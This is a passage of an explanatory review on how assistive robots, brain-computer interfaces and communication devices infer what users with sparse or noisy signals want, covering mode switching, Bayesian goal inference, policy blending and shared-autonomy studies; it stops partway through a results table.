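# Inferring what users want when they can send only sparse or noisy signals

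## People with few or unreliable signals, and what a machine must fill in

Some people cannot use their hands or voices well enough to operate ordinary equipment. They control robot arms, wheelchairs, computers and speech devices with whatever signals they can produce, such as a breath, a tilt of the head, a press of a single switch, gaze direction, or electrical activity in the muscles or brain. These signals carry little information, and machines often misread them. A robot arm needs a full set of instructions before it can move, and a speech device needs whole words, so the machine has to fill in what the user could not send. Researchers study how it should do this in assistive robotics, brain-computer interfaces, and augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), which covers tools and methods that supplement or replace speech.

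### The users and their devices

Much of this work concerns people with spinal cord injury, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), cerebral palsy or stroke. A spinal cord injury high in the neck can paralyse all four limbs and leave thinking intact. ALS progressively damages the nerve cells that control the muscles. More than 80% of people with ALS have difficulty with speech and communication, and most become unable to speak at all, according to *Rehabilitation Interventions in Adults with Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*. Cerebral palsy begins in early childhood and affects movement, often including the movements of speech. A stroke can impair movement or speech, and in rare cases leaves a person in the locked-in state, conscious but almost wholly unable to move. *Ability-based Keyboards for Augmentative and Alternative Communication* reports that about 5 million Americans have speech impairments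 that require augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), some of whom also lack the dexterity to use an ordinary keyboard or phone.

The roboticist Brenna Argall writes in *Turning Assistive Machines into Assistive Robots* (2015) that, paradoxically, the more severe a person's motor impairment, the harder it often is for them to operate the machines that might help. Someone who cannot manage a joystick may steer a wheelchair by blowing and sucking on a straw (a sip-and-puff device) or with proximity sensors in the headrest (a head array). These interfaces generally transmit one dimension at a time and occasionally two. They also send preset amounts, whereas a joystick's output grows with how far the user pushes it.

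A scanning switch requires only one movement. The screen highlights rows of letters or symbols in turn, and the user presses the switch when the right row lights up. The device then steps through the items in that row until the user presses again. *Telling tales*, an article on why people abandon communication technology, puts the speed at one to two words per minute.

Gaze trackers let people type faster, by looking at keys. They can be tiring and depend on good calibration, as *AdaptType* (2026) notes in presenting a text-entry system for people with upper-body impairments. Dictation works badly for many of the same people because speech recognition is unreliable for impaired speech. Gaze typing also occupies the eyes, which the user needs for checking the text. This is one reason to use muscle sensors, which record a muscle's electrical activity (electromyography, or EMG) and can detect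 a slight contraction. *LowKeyEMG* (2025), which describes typing with such sensors and a reduced set of keys, cites an earlier EMG system that reached 17 words per minute from handwriting movements. That system was designed for first-time users in general, so the figure doesn't indicate how fast a person with weak or spastic muscles would type.

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns recorded brain activity into commands or text. Most non-invasive BCIs use electrodes on the scalp, but the skull weakens the signal, which limits accuracy and speed, as Edelman, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*. One common design shows a grid of letters whose rows and columns flash in random order. When the letter the user is attending to lights up, the brain produces a characteristic response, the P300, and the software looks for the row and column that evoked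 it. Electrodes inside the skull give cleaner signals but require surgery. In *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, Constantin (2026) reported that one man with ALS has used an implant daily and independently over two years to speak with 99% accuracy.

### How slow the channels are

Conversational speech runs at about 120 to 185 words per minute. Waller, Griffiths and Kristensson (2025), in *‘What I Think about When I Type about Talking’*, compare that with 8 to 10 words per minute for people who type with gaze, a mouse or one finger, and about 1.7 for people who use switch scanning. At 1.7 words per minute, a fifteen-word request that takes six or seven seconds to say takes almost nine minutes to type.

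Koester and Arthanat pooled 39 studies in *Text Entry Rate Of Access Interfaces Used By People With Physical Impairments*. They included only publicly available interfaces and only results from participants with physical impairments.

| Access method | People | Mean words per minute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 50 | 15.42 | 3.5–32.2 |
| Physical keyboard | 164 | 12.47 | 1.2–48 |
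| On-screen keyboard, moving a cursor | 52 | 4.24 | 0.6–11.82 |
| On-screen keyboard, scanning | 34 | 1.67 | 0.51–6.51 |
| Brain-computer interface | 4 | 0.66 | 0.56–0.72 |

The BCI row is based on four people and predates the recent implants. The ranges matter as much as the means, because the fastest person using scanning was faster than the average cursor user. Most of the cursor users steered with the head, hand or chin, which may explain why their average is below the 8 to 10 that Waller and her co-authors give for a group that includes gaze typists.

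### Too few controls for the arm: mode switching

Movement raises a similar difficulty. A degree of freedom is one independent direction in which a device can move or a user can give input. A powered wheelchair has two, heading and speed, and a two-axis joystick covers both. But the same joystick supplies only two of the seven numbers needed to control the hand of a seven-joint robot arm: three for position, three for orientation, and one for opening and closing the gripper.

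The standard remedy is mode switching, in which the joystick controls only some of the robot's degrees of freedom at a time and the user changes which. Controlling seven quantities with two axes takes at least four modes. In *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots*, Losey, Jeon and colleagues (2021) give the example of eating tofu with a fork. The user lines the fork up above the tofu in one mode, switches modes to tilt it for cutting, and switches again to push it down. The user then returns to the tilting mode to bring the fork upright, and switches once more to stab the piece. One bite therefore takes four mode switches, if the user never has to correct anything.

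Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa (2016), in *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, measured how much time people spend switching modes. Six people without disabilities used a three-axis joystick to make a robot arm dial 911, pour water from a pitcher and unscrew a jar. Changing modes took up 17.4% of their time. They each made more than 100 switches on average over about half an hour, and they got no quicker at it. The researchers also interviewed three people who used such an arm every day at home. All three had trouble with modes. They found it hard to remember which mode the arm was in, and they often gave up on elementary tasks such as eating and relied on their caregivers.

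Mode switching was still the standard way to control robotic arms when Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) published *Point and Go*. Using it, their eleven participants, again without disabilities, needed 112 seconds and about eleven mode switches per task. People who need these arms may well take longer. *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* recounts the case of an expert user who told interviewers that bringing a piece of fruit to the mouth could take up to 45 minutes.

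Some of this comes from how the controls work, not from a lack of information. Wang and her co-authors changed what the joystick axes do, so that the user points the robot's hand and then drives it in that direction. Times fell to 77 seconds and switches to about seven, although the software didn't guess what users wanted. Fitting the controls to the individual also helps. *Independence in the Home* (2023) follows Henry, a non-speaking man with quadriplegia who drives a mobile robot with head movements. He changes modes with a single, double or triple click or by holding the button down, and the team revised these patterns twice during the study after hearing his views. One mode is idle, which lets him move his head without moving the robot.

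The next step is for the machine to change modes by itself. This is a modest form of shared autonomy, in which the user's input and the machine's decisions together determine what a device does. Herlant and her co-authors tried it with a simulated robot on a flat map, using a path-finding program to work out which mode would get the user to the goal soonest. Participants were comfortable with the help and felt that the modes changed where they would have changed them. But the program was given the goal, and the computation grows very quickly with the number of dimensions.

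*LAMS* (Tao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to map a joystick's four directions to robot arm motions. When the user pauses for 1.5 seconds, the model receives a text description of where the arm and the objects are, and picks the most likely motion for each direction. If the user overrides a choice by hand, the system turns the correction into a rule for next time. Ten participants made fewer manual mode switches with this method on two long tasks. The method doesn't need a list of goals in advance, but it still depends on a guess about what the user is trying to do, and the user has to notice when the guess is wrong.

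### What the user wants, and two ways to get it wrong

"What the user wants" can mean several things, and much confusion in this field comes from mixing them up. At the lowest level, intent is the command the person meant to send, such as "joystick right" or the letter W. At the next level, it is the goal of the current task, such as getting a bite of tofu, or, in communication, the message the person means to convey.

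Thompson, Blain-Moraes and Huggins (2013), in *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication*, make a similar distinction. They assess the part of a BCI that turns brain signals into selections separately from the part that turns selections into meaning, for example by correcting errors. Success at one level does not guarantee success at another. A speller that selects the wrong letter may still deliver the intended message if it then corrects the word. It can also record every letter correctly and then complete the sentence with something the user would never have said.

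Errors differ in kind as well as in amount. Channel noise is a difference between what the user meant to send and what the machine recorded. On the arm that Herlant and her co-authors tested, users entered gripper mode by pressing two buttons at once. If they let go of one slightly early, the arm could land in translation or wrist mode, which they hadn't chosen. A choice error is a mistake in the user's decision about what would serve their aims. For example, a user might ask for wrist mode and get it, but find that it doesn't help.

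A machine restores the user's decision when it removes channel noise, but replaces that decision when it corrects a choice error. Channel noise, choice errors and behaviour that is not an error can all look the same in the recorded data. In the flat-map experiments, the shortest route on one map was a tunnel through an obstacle. Users on that map were in the fastest mode only 73% of the time, compared with 93% on an empty map. They were wrong the rest of the time only if speed was what they cared about. When the experimenters added a delay to each mode change, some users took a longer route that needed fewer changes. A program that measured distance alone would have treated this sensible decision as a mistake. In the earlier tests with the real arm, some people changed their minds in mid-reach about where to grasp an object.

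### Measuring a weak signal

Engineers have a standard measure for how much a selection conveys. *Brain computer interface (BCI) operation optimizing information transfer rates* gives the formula for the bits per selection, B, when the user has N options and the machine reads the choice correctly with probability P:

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

The term log₂ N is the information a perfect device would convey, and the other two terms subtract what is lost to errors. A two-way switch that never fails conveys one bit per press. If the machine reads the switch correctly 95% of the time, each press conveys 1 − 0.07 − 0.22, or 0.71 bits. At 70%, it conveys 1 − 0.36 − 0.52, or 0.12 bits. Accuracy has fallen by about a quarter but information by five sixths, so one press of the better switch conveys about as much information as six presses of the worse one. At 50%, the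 machine's reading is no better than a coin toss, and B is zero.

A switch that gives the right answer only 70% of the time is a realistic case. *It takes two (seconds)* tested a two-choice brain-computer interface (BCI) that uses light to measure changes in blood flow. Decoding single trials gave the right answer 68% of the time on average, and analysing whole runs of trials gave it 86% of the time. The researchers regard anything above 70% as sufficient for two-choice communication when the sample is ten answers. *A systematic review of research on augmentative and alternative communication brain-computer interface systems* found that 62% of the studies reported a mean or median accuracy of at least 70% for participants with disabilities in one or more conditions.

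The same threshold is used for quite different devices. *The ASME-speller*, which describes a sound-based device with 30 options, also treats 70% accuracy as enough for effective communication. By the formula, a 30-option device at that accuracy carries about 2.6 bits per selection, more than twenty times as much as the two-way switch. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the number of options and the time each selection takes.

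Thompson and her co-authors point out that the formula assumes the same accuracy for every option and spreads errors evenly over the wrong ones. In a P300 speller, however, errors can cluster in the correct row or column. The formula also treats all options as equally likely before the user does anything. People's habits and language are much more predictable than that, and machines can exploit this.

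### How a machine combines habit with a signal

A system's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to possible goals or words before the user sends any signal. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the signals to produce the system's belief, which is the updated set of probabilities. For two options, the rule multiplies the odds of the first over the second by how many times more likely the observed signal is under the first than under the second.

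Suppose a kitchen robot can bring coffee or water. The user habitually chooses coffee nine times as often as water, so the prior odds are 9 to 1 for coffee. This time the user wants water, and presses a two-way switch for water as many times as needed.

If the machine reads the switch correctly 70% of the time, a reading of "water" is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, times as likely when the user wants water as when they want coffee. One such reading lowers the odds for coffee from 9 to 3.9, a second lowers them to 1.7, and a third lowers them to about 0.7, which gives water a probability of 59%. Each misreading cancels one correct reading, so the machine favors water only once correct readings outnumber misreadings by three. Each press adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to that lead on average, so reaching three takes an average of 3/0.4 = 7.5 presses.

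With the 95% switch, a reading of "water" counts for 0.95/0.05, or 19. One correct reading outweighs the habit and puts water at 68%.

The gap widens if the robot waits until it is 90% sure before it moves. The user of the 70% switch then needs 15 presses on average, and the user of the 95% switch needs a little over two. Both calculations assume that misreadings are independent. A gaze tracker that has slipped out of calibration may err in the same direction every time, and looking again then adds much less information than it would if the errors were independent.

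Now suppose the robot acts after a single press. With the 70% switch, it will bring coffee whatever the user does, because one reading from that switch cannot outweigh prior odds of 9 to 1. If those odds are accurate, always bringing coffee succeeds nine times in ten, while obeying the switch succeeds only seven times in ten. But always bringing coffee fails every time the user wants something unusual. The noisier the signal, the more the robot relies on its prior, so people with the weakest signals depend most on assumptions about what they usually want.

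Robots apply the same rule to longer lists. Losey and his co-authors describe systems that estimate how likely the user is to want each object within reach, update those estimates with each joystick movement, and steer towards a target as its probability rises. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, find that such methods are easy to interpret but depend heavily on the quality of their models and priors, particularly because muscle and brain signals vary between people and from day to day.

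Researchers have drawn four conclusions about what the machine should do. Some think it should infer the user's goal and help achieve it, doing more of the work as its estimate becomes more certain. Others think it can help without settling on a goal, by choosing actions that would serve many goals or keep more outcomes within the user's reach. A third group would rather improve the sensors and the decoding, so that the machine has less to guess. A fourth would let users set how much help they get, correct it and stop it.

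## The case for inferring the goal and helping towards it

Most everyday movements have a purpose that a bystander could name, such as picking up a cup or opening a drawer. A machine can work out most of the movement from that purpose. Suppose a robot arm needs seven numbers fifteen times a second. A five-second reach then takes 525 numbers, but if eight objects are on the table, the user's choice among them is only three bits. A switch could not steer the arm directly, but it could convey that choice. By the formula for bits per selection, this would take at least four or five presses if the switch works 95% of the time, and about 25 if it works 70% of the time.

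People who favour goal inference conclude that the user should choose the goal and the machine should do the rest. Most also want the machine to infer that choice from the user's ordinary steering. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, accept that a user could sometimes pick an object and a grasp on a screen instead. They argue that predicting the goal from motion is often faster and more natural, and that it lets users change their minds by heading for something else. The machine then has to work out the goal and decide how much of the movement to take over.

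### Scoring each movement against each goal

Goal inference assumes that people move fairly efficiently towards what they want. The program lists the possible goals and works out the best command for reaching each one from the current position. It then raises the probability of the goals whose best command is close to the one the user sent.

BRACE, a system that Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) describe in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, does this in a typical way. It gives an input h, made at position x by a user who wants goal g, the probability

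P(h | x, g) ∝ exp(−β · cost(h | x, g))

Most of the cost is the angle between the user's push and the straight line to the goal, in radians, with a weight of 0.7. The remainder, with a weight of 0.3, reflects how far the strength of the push differs from the ideal for that distance. The number β sets how closely the program expects the user to follow the best path. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with every input so far:

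P(g | inputs) ∝ P(g) × P(h₁ | x₁, g) × P(h₂ | x₂, g) × …

Suppose a cup stands 30 degrees to the left of the robot's hand and a bottle 30 degrees to the right, at equal distances and with equal priors. The user pushes the joystick 5 degrees left of straight ahead, which is 25 degrees from the cup's direction and 35 degrees from the bottle's. With β at 10, the value that Farhadi and her co-authors fitted to recorded movements, this push is 3.4 times as likely if the user wants the cup as if they want the bottle. Three such pushes, made before the hand has moved far, bring the odds to 39 to 1 in favor of the cup, a probability of 97.5%.

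The answer depends heavily on β. With a value of 1, which might suit someone with a strong tremor, each input would multiply the odds by only 1.13, and the program would need thirty inputs to become equally sure. As with the two-way switch, the calculation treats inputs as independent, although three joystick readings in a fifth of a second may be one push. BRACE partly compensates by smoothing its probabilities over time and calibrating them against recorded data.

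BRACE's inference module was tested on 194 cursor movements not used to fit it. It identified the right goal 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path, 91.2% at the halfway point and 98.7% at three quarters. These figures support the claim that a machine can often recognise a goal well before the user reaches it, at least for people who steer a cursor reasonably straight.

The hand's route so far is often a better guide to the user's goal than its current position. Dragan and Srinivasa compared a rule that picks the object nearest to the hand with one that picks the object the user would have made the smallest detour to reach. Suppose object A was 30 centimetres from the starting point and object B was 50. The hand has travelled 20 centimetres, and is now 20 from A and 31 from B. A is nearer, but reaching it by this route would take 40 centimetres instead of 30. Reaching B would take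 51 instead of 50, so B is the better guess.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested both rules on recordings of eight students who controlled a robot arm with their own body movements. The rule that used the whole path picked the right object for significantly more of each movement than the nearest-object rule did. The target was always the farther of two objects, which put the nearest-object rule at a disadvantage, but they estimated that it would have done worse even without this.

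Real users don't always take short routes. Some of the students moved one joint at a time to break up the problem. Someone who has to switch modes will also move along one axis and then another, and a program designed for straight paths may infer the wrong goal from the first leg. Programs can learn a more realistic model from recordings of people steering by estimating what their movements seem to minimize, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The recordings should come from people who use the same device and have similar impairments.

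### Blending the two commands

Once the program has a likely goal, it can compute its own command for getting there. Dragan and Srinivasa proposed combining this with the user's command by weighted average, and developed the idea in a longer article, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013):

robot's action = (1 − α)U + αP

U is the user's command, P is the command the machine predicts the user would want, and α is the machine's share of control, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Many earlier methods fit the same formula. For example, a robot arm that takes over near an object switches α from 0 to 1 at a set distance.

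Blending the user's command with the machine's lets the user be less exact. If the user steers 20 degrees off target and the machine steers straight at it, averaging the two commands at equal speed moves the hand 10 degrees off target. Repeating the correction as the hand advances brings it closer to the line to the target.

Dragan and Srinivasa recommend raising α as the machine becomes more confident in its prediction. One of their measures of confidence is max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the hand's distance from the predicted goal and D is a cut-off. With a cut-off of 40 centimetres, confidence is 0.25 when the hand is 30 centimetres away and 0.75 when it is 10 centimetres away. At 40 centimetres or more, confidence is zero and the user gets no help.

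Their experiment tested how fast α should rise. A "timid" setting increased the machine's share gradually and never took full control, while an "aggressive" one took over as soon as confidence passed a threshold. The eight students used both settings on easy and hard reaches, and the researchers made the machine start with the wrong object in half the tasks. When the machine was right and the reach was hard, every student was faster with the aggressive setting. When it was wrong, the timid setting was significantly faster. Dragan and Srinivasa calculated that aggressive help would save time overall if the machine were wrong in less than 16% of cases.

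BRACE's inference module is wrong 25.4% of the time after a quarter of the path and 8.8% of the time after half, so it would meet that standard only at the later point. The comparison is at most a rough guide because the tasks were so different, but it is a reason to help gently at first and more firmly later, as blending does when α rises with confidence.

However, the average of two good commands can be a bad command. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead, and the user steers 45 degrees left around it while the machine steers 45 degrees right. Either route is safe, but averaging the commands with equal weights cancels their sideways parts, and the robot drives straight at the obstacle at 71% of full speed.

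Dragan and Srinivasa proved that if blending leaves the robot stuck, some user command will get it moving again, except in the unlikely case that the machine cancels out every command the user could give. The proof doesn't rule out collisions, so a blending system needs a separate check on the combined command. The user also has to notice the conflict and steer out of it, which is hardest for people whose signals are slow or noisy.

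### Helping before the goal is clear

Confidence-based blending gives little help early in a movement, when several goals are still plausible. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, argued that a robot can often help before it is confident of the goal. If the user might want any of three objects at the far end of a table, moving the robot's hand towards that end helps whichever one they want.

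They treated the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting when something important is hidden. In this case the hidden thing is the user's goal. An exact solution would have to consider every way in which future inputs might change the belief, which is generally too much to compute. Hindsight optimisation simplifies this by assuming that the goal will become known immediately after the next action. The program then works as follows:

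1. It updates its belief b(g), the probability of each goal g, from the user's inputs.
2. For each goal, it estimates the total cost Q of taking an action a now and then completing the task in the best way for that goal.
3. It weights these costs by the probabilities and adds them up: expected cost of a = Σ b(g) · Q(a, g).
4. It moves in the direction that lowers the expected cost fastest, and repeats the process when the next input arrives.

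In the 2015 version, the cost function combined a term based on the distance to the goal with a penalty for departing from the user's command. Because of the penalty, the user's command affects the calculation even when the machine assigns a high probability to one goal.

Suppose the user gives no input and two equally likely goals are the same distance away, one 30 degrees to the robot's left and the other 30 degrees to its right. If the robot were certain of either goal, it would move towards it at full speed. Because the goals are equally likely, the robot averages the two movements. Their leftward and rightward parts cancel, so it moves straight ahead at cos 30°, or about 0.87, of full speed. A method that waits until it is confident in one goal would keep the robot still.

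As the hand advances, the angle between the goals widens. When they are 60 degrees to each side of the hand, the robot moves at half speed, and when the hand is directly between them, the robot stops and waits for the user. If a push to the left then raises the probability of the left-hand goal to 75%, the robot moves left at half speed. The robot's confidence therefore affects how much it helps only where the goals call for different movements.

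How much this matters depends on how often the goal is unclear. In the same group's later study of a robot feeding task, a method that waited for confidence in a goal assisted only 31% of the time. Javdani and his co-authors point out that clutter makes predicting a single goal difficult and sometimes impossible. Kitchens and dining tables are usually cluttered.

The method can also leave the choice of grasp open. In the researchers' example, the robot can grasp a ball in 16 ways. For each object, the program considers only the best grasp from the current position, so it doesn't need to know which grasp the user has in mind. As one object becomes much more likely than the others, the robot turns its hand to suit that object. In their experiment, participants steered only the hand's position and pressed a button to close it, while the robot handled the rotation.

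Hindsight optimisation doesn't automatically solve the obstacle problem, because it also adds up pulls in different directions. It could in principle avoid collisions by penalising them under every goal, but the 2015 version didn't do this. It also never moves just to find out what the user wants, which Javdani and his co-authors see as an advantage because users would probably find such movements frustrating. Their participants finished faster and used the joystick less with hindsight optimisation than with blending, but didn't clearly prefer it.

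### Finding the goals without a list

All of these methods need a list of possible goals. For many years researchers usually supplied the list by hand, along with the position of every object. That works in a laboratory, but in a home people bring in new objects and move them around.

In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) replaced the list with a camera on the robot's wrist. Their system, VOSA, counts the objects in view with a standard image-recognition program, sorts the camera's depth measurements into that many clusters, and treats the centre of each as a possible goal. It ranks the goals by how close they are and how well the user's command points towards them, and blends with α capped at 0.8. The user can always resist the robot, or let it carry on by releasing the joystick.

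Eighteen people from a university campus tested VOSA. When they moved two objects onto pedestals, it was faster than unassisted control and came within about 10% of the time of a system given the objects' locations in advance. It also beat unassisted control when a person kept putting new bottles on the table for the robot to shelve. In another task, the researchers left the real target off the comparison system's list, and users did better with no help than with that system. VOSA still needed the researchers to specify where objects should go and the recognition program to report the correct number of objects.

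A camera can locate objects, but their positions don't show what the user wants to do with them. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who moves a jar of pasta towards a laptop and a cooking pot. Even if the laptop is nearer, the user almost certainly wants to pour the pasta into the pot. The paper's system gets this kind of common sense from a vision-language model, a model trained on large amounts of text and images.

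While the user drives the robot, CASPER asks the model in the background to list actions that make sense in the scene, such as picking up the jar or opening the door. It then shows the model recent camera images, with the objects and the gripper's path marked, and asks which action the user intends. It asks this several times in parallel and makes a suggestion only if enough of the answers agree. The user presses a key to accept or reject the suggestion. If the user accepts, the robot carries out the action using a library of skills and then hands back control.

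Thirteen able-bodied participants completed 88.9% of tasks with CASPER and 76.4% without assistance. The average time fell from 256 seconds without assistance to 218.5 with CASPER. With two older methods, which inferred the target from distance or from the history of inputs, participants completed only 40.3% and 45.0% of tasks, even though CASPER supplied the skill to use. In these tasks, wrong help was worse than no help. Asking for confirmation also suits people who can send few signals, since answering yes or no takes only one press of a reliable switch, though an unreliable switch may need several.

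Inferring only the current action may not be enough for the robot to continue. Someone who picks up an apple could be about to put it on a plate or hand it to a guest. In *I See What You Want*, Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) used 6,600 recordings of robots at work to train a model to name both the current action and its purpose. They scored its descriptions by how close they were in meaning to the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Their model scored about 0.82 for both actions and purposes, while the best of six other models scored 0.58 for actions and 0.56 for purposes. When neither description had appeared in training, their model scored 0.73 for actions and 0.72 for purposes.

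Most of that performance came from the scene and from what the robot had already done. A version of the model that was given only the first moment of each action, before the operator had moved, still scored 0.79 on both levels. Adding the movement raised the score by about 0.03. This is encouraging for people who can send very little. But it also means the prediction is mostly a prior and, like the coffee robot's, it fails users who want something unusual. In trials with a real arm, the operator had to approve the stated purpose before the robot took over.

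### Steering a robot foundation model

CASPER can only do what is in its library of skills. Robot foundation models are more flexible. They learn from very large collections of robot recordings and produce movements directly from camera images and an instruction in words, but they are not yet reliable enough to work alone. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5, one of the best, succeeded in about 47% of trials in a large real-world comparison. It also observes that such models often interpret the task correctly but fail at contact, when the robot has to grasp, insert or release something.

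Assistron divides the work accordingly. The user gives a spoken instruction, and the foundation model makes the large movements. The system alerts the user when the wrist camera shows the hand near an object and the model is about to open or close the gripper. The user then takes over the gripper and guides the hand with a joystick. The user can also step in at any other time by moving the joystick.

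During these corrections, Assistron treats the joystick command as a noisy measurement of the movement the user wants. The foundation model supplies the prior, a range of movements that would make sense, and Assistron combines the two using Bayes' rule.

This can avoid the problem with averages. Suppose the model treats two routes round an obstacle as equally good, one 45 degrees left and the other 45 degrees right, each with a spread of 10 degrees. The joystick reads 20 degrees left, with an expected error of 30 degrees. If the program had settled on the right-hand route, blending the two directions equally would send the robot 12.5 degrees right of straight ahead, into the obstacle. Bayes' rule makes the left-hand route six times as likely as the right-hand one and puts the best direction at 42.5 degrees left. The user's imprecise push determines the side, while the exact angle comes mostly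 from the model. If the program assumes a smaller joystick error, it follows the user more closely.

Assistron approximates this calculation without retraining the foundation model. The model generates a movement by refining random numbers in steps, and Assistron shifts them towards the user's command at each step. In a test in which people put a grape in a drawer, paths were shorter with Assistron than with ordinary blending or direct control.

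Seventeen able-bodied novices also used Assistron for a longer five-part task, which included opening a drawer and putting a pen in a cup. They completed 91.3% of the parts, compared with 96.3% by joystick alone and 13.7% when the foundation model followed spoken instructions without joystick help. Assistron was slightly slower than the joystick alone (324.5 seconds against 305.9), but participants had to steer or speak for only 56.5% of that time. Those who were slowest with the joystick saved the most time with Assistron.

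That last result suggests that people with motor impairments could benefit more than these averages indicate, but Song and his co-authors have not yet tested this with them. The need for spoken instructions is an obstacle for people with impaired speech. Users can correct a clumsy grasp with the joystick, but they cannot reliably use it to recover when the model misinterprets the instruction.

### Learning how much to help

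In most of these systems the designers choose how the machine's share of control depends on its confidence, but BRACE learns this relationship. One part of the program calculates the probability of each goal, and a neural network sets the machine's share from all of these probabilities and the positions of nearby obstacles. Farhadi and her co-authors trained the two parts together, so when badly timed help led to a bad result, the training adjusted the inference as well as the amount of help.

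The inference module should be trained along with the rest of the program because some mistakes about the user's goal do more harm than others. Confusing two goals that lie in the same direction hardly matters, but confusing two on opposite sides of a wall can make the attempt fail. A program trained only to predict goals treats both errors as equally important. In the researchers' tests, a version with a fixed, separately trained inference module succeeded 81.5% of the time. Continuing to train the same module along with the rest raised this to 94.9%.

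Twelve people used BRACE to steer a cursor to targets among obstacles. They succeeded in 98.3% of attempts and took 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 72.1% and 8.4 seconds without help. The machine's share of control averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clearer. It was high in narrow passages and low in open space. BRACE also worked with flawed guidance, succeeding 90.5% of the time when paired with a path-planning program that succeeded only 63.1% of the time by itself.

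Farhadi and her co-authors also give a mathematical argument that using the probabilities of all the possible goals is better than acting only on the most likely one. Their theorem is about the loss compared with help chosen by someone who knows the goal, so it doesn't directly show an advantage over acting on the most likely goal. The experiments are better evidence, but the researchers screened the cursor users for neurological conditions that could affect their movement, and tested the robot-arm tasks only in simulation with an artificial user.

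### Copilots for a brain-computer interface

Jonathan Kao's group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested goal inference with a much weaker signal and included a participant with paralysis. *Brain-computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) describes the group's scalp-electrode system, in which a decoder estimates the direction the user wants to move in, and a second program, the copilot, infers the target and helps the user reach it.

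Four people took part, three without motor impairments and one with paralysis. They used one copilot to move a cursor to eight targets on a screen, and another to pick up blocks with a robot arm and put them in chosen places. With the cursor copilot, the participant with paralysis hit 3.9 times as many targets in a given time as with the decoder alone. With the robot-arm copilot, he could move the blocks one after another, which he could not do without it.

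The gain is large because steering a cursor with scalp recordings is slow, while choosing among eight targets takes only three bits. The result also comes from one person on a task with few possible goals. With more objects in reach, the user would have to send more bits, and the copilot would have more chances to head for the wrong object.

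## The case for helping without settling on a goal

A robot arm can keep a full cup upright whether the user is carrying it to the table, the sink or a guest. A wheelchair can slow down before a wall whichever room its driver is heading for. These machines remove difficulties that would arise whatever the user wanted, so they don't have to infer the goal.

People who favour this kind of help point out that goal inference can fail badly. The user's real goal may be missing from the program's list, and Belsare and colleagues found that users may then do worse than with no help. A program can avoid picking the wrong goal by not picking one at all. It can instead correct commands that would be bad for any purpose, limit movement to directions that suit the task, or act to bring more outcomes within the user's reach.

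### Correcting only bad commands

In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) proposed that a machine should carry out the user's command unless it is much worse than the best one available. In that case, the machine should substitute the most similar command that is good enough.

To apply this rule, the program needs a score for every action it could take. The score, Q, estimates how much reward will follow if the program takes that action now and acts well afterwards. The program learns these scores by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. An action a is good enough if

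Q(a) − Q(worst) ≥ (1 − α) · [Q(best) − Q(worst)]

The number α is the machine's tolerance. A higher α gives the user more control, which is the opposite of how α works in blending. At 0 the machine always takes the best action, and at 1 it always obeys the user.

Suppose α is 0.6 and the best action scores 10 points more than the worst. The machine then obeys any command that scores at least 4 points more than the worst. It executes a command unchanged if it scores 5 points more, but replaces one that scores only 2 more. The rule also avoids the trouble that blending has with obstacles. If the user steers left around an obstacle and the machine would have gone right, the machine goes left because left scores high enough.

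The reward has two parts. The designers write the first, which covers things that matter for any goal, such as not tipping over. The second is a signal at the end of each attempt that indicates whether it succeeded. Nobody has to list the possible goals, but the program receives the user's commands as input and can learn how they relate to the target, so it does some goal inference without explicitly identifying a goal.

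Twelve people tested the method on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The program had no access to the flags' location. With its help, every participant landed successfully more often and crashed less. They were also better than the program alone at landing in the right place, though they crashed more often. Participants found the help somewhat inconsistent and thought it steadied the craft too aggressively, slowing the descent.

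In a smaller test, four people landed a real drone on a pad with its camera pointing at a chosen object. The program knew where the pad was but not which object the user had in mind. Users turned the drone to face the object, then released the keys and let the program fly to the pad.

How much the program helps depends on whom it trained with. Reddy and colleagues created a simulated player who steered sideways but never used the main engine. This player landed in 46% of attempts with a program trained on the same behaviour, and in at most 10% with programs trained on other players or without a player. Training on one person's behaviour could suit people with unusual movements, but they would have to help train the system. *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022) describes this inability to generalise to other users and environments as the method's main limitation.

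Interventional Diffusion Assistance (IDA) applies a stricter condition, replacing the user's command with a copilot's only if the copilot's command scores higher under every possible goal. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) trained the copilot on an expert's actions with all information about the goal removed. The copilot adds random noise to the user's command and then removes noise step by step, which moves the command closer to something an expert might do. A second program then compares the two commands' scores under each goal.

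Suppose a spacecraft could land at any of nine sites and is about to tip over. Levelling it is better for all nine, so IDA overrides a command that would tip it further. If the user thrusts left and the copilot would thrust right, the copilot's command is better only for sites on the right, so IDA keeps the user's command.

Eight people played Lunar Lander with a two-joystick game controller under three conditions.

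| Outcome of attempts | No help | Copilot always active | IDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed at the target | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
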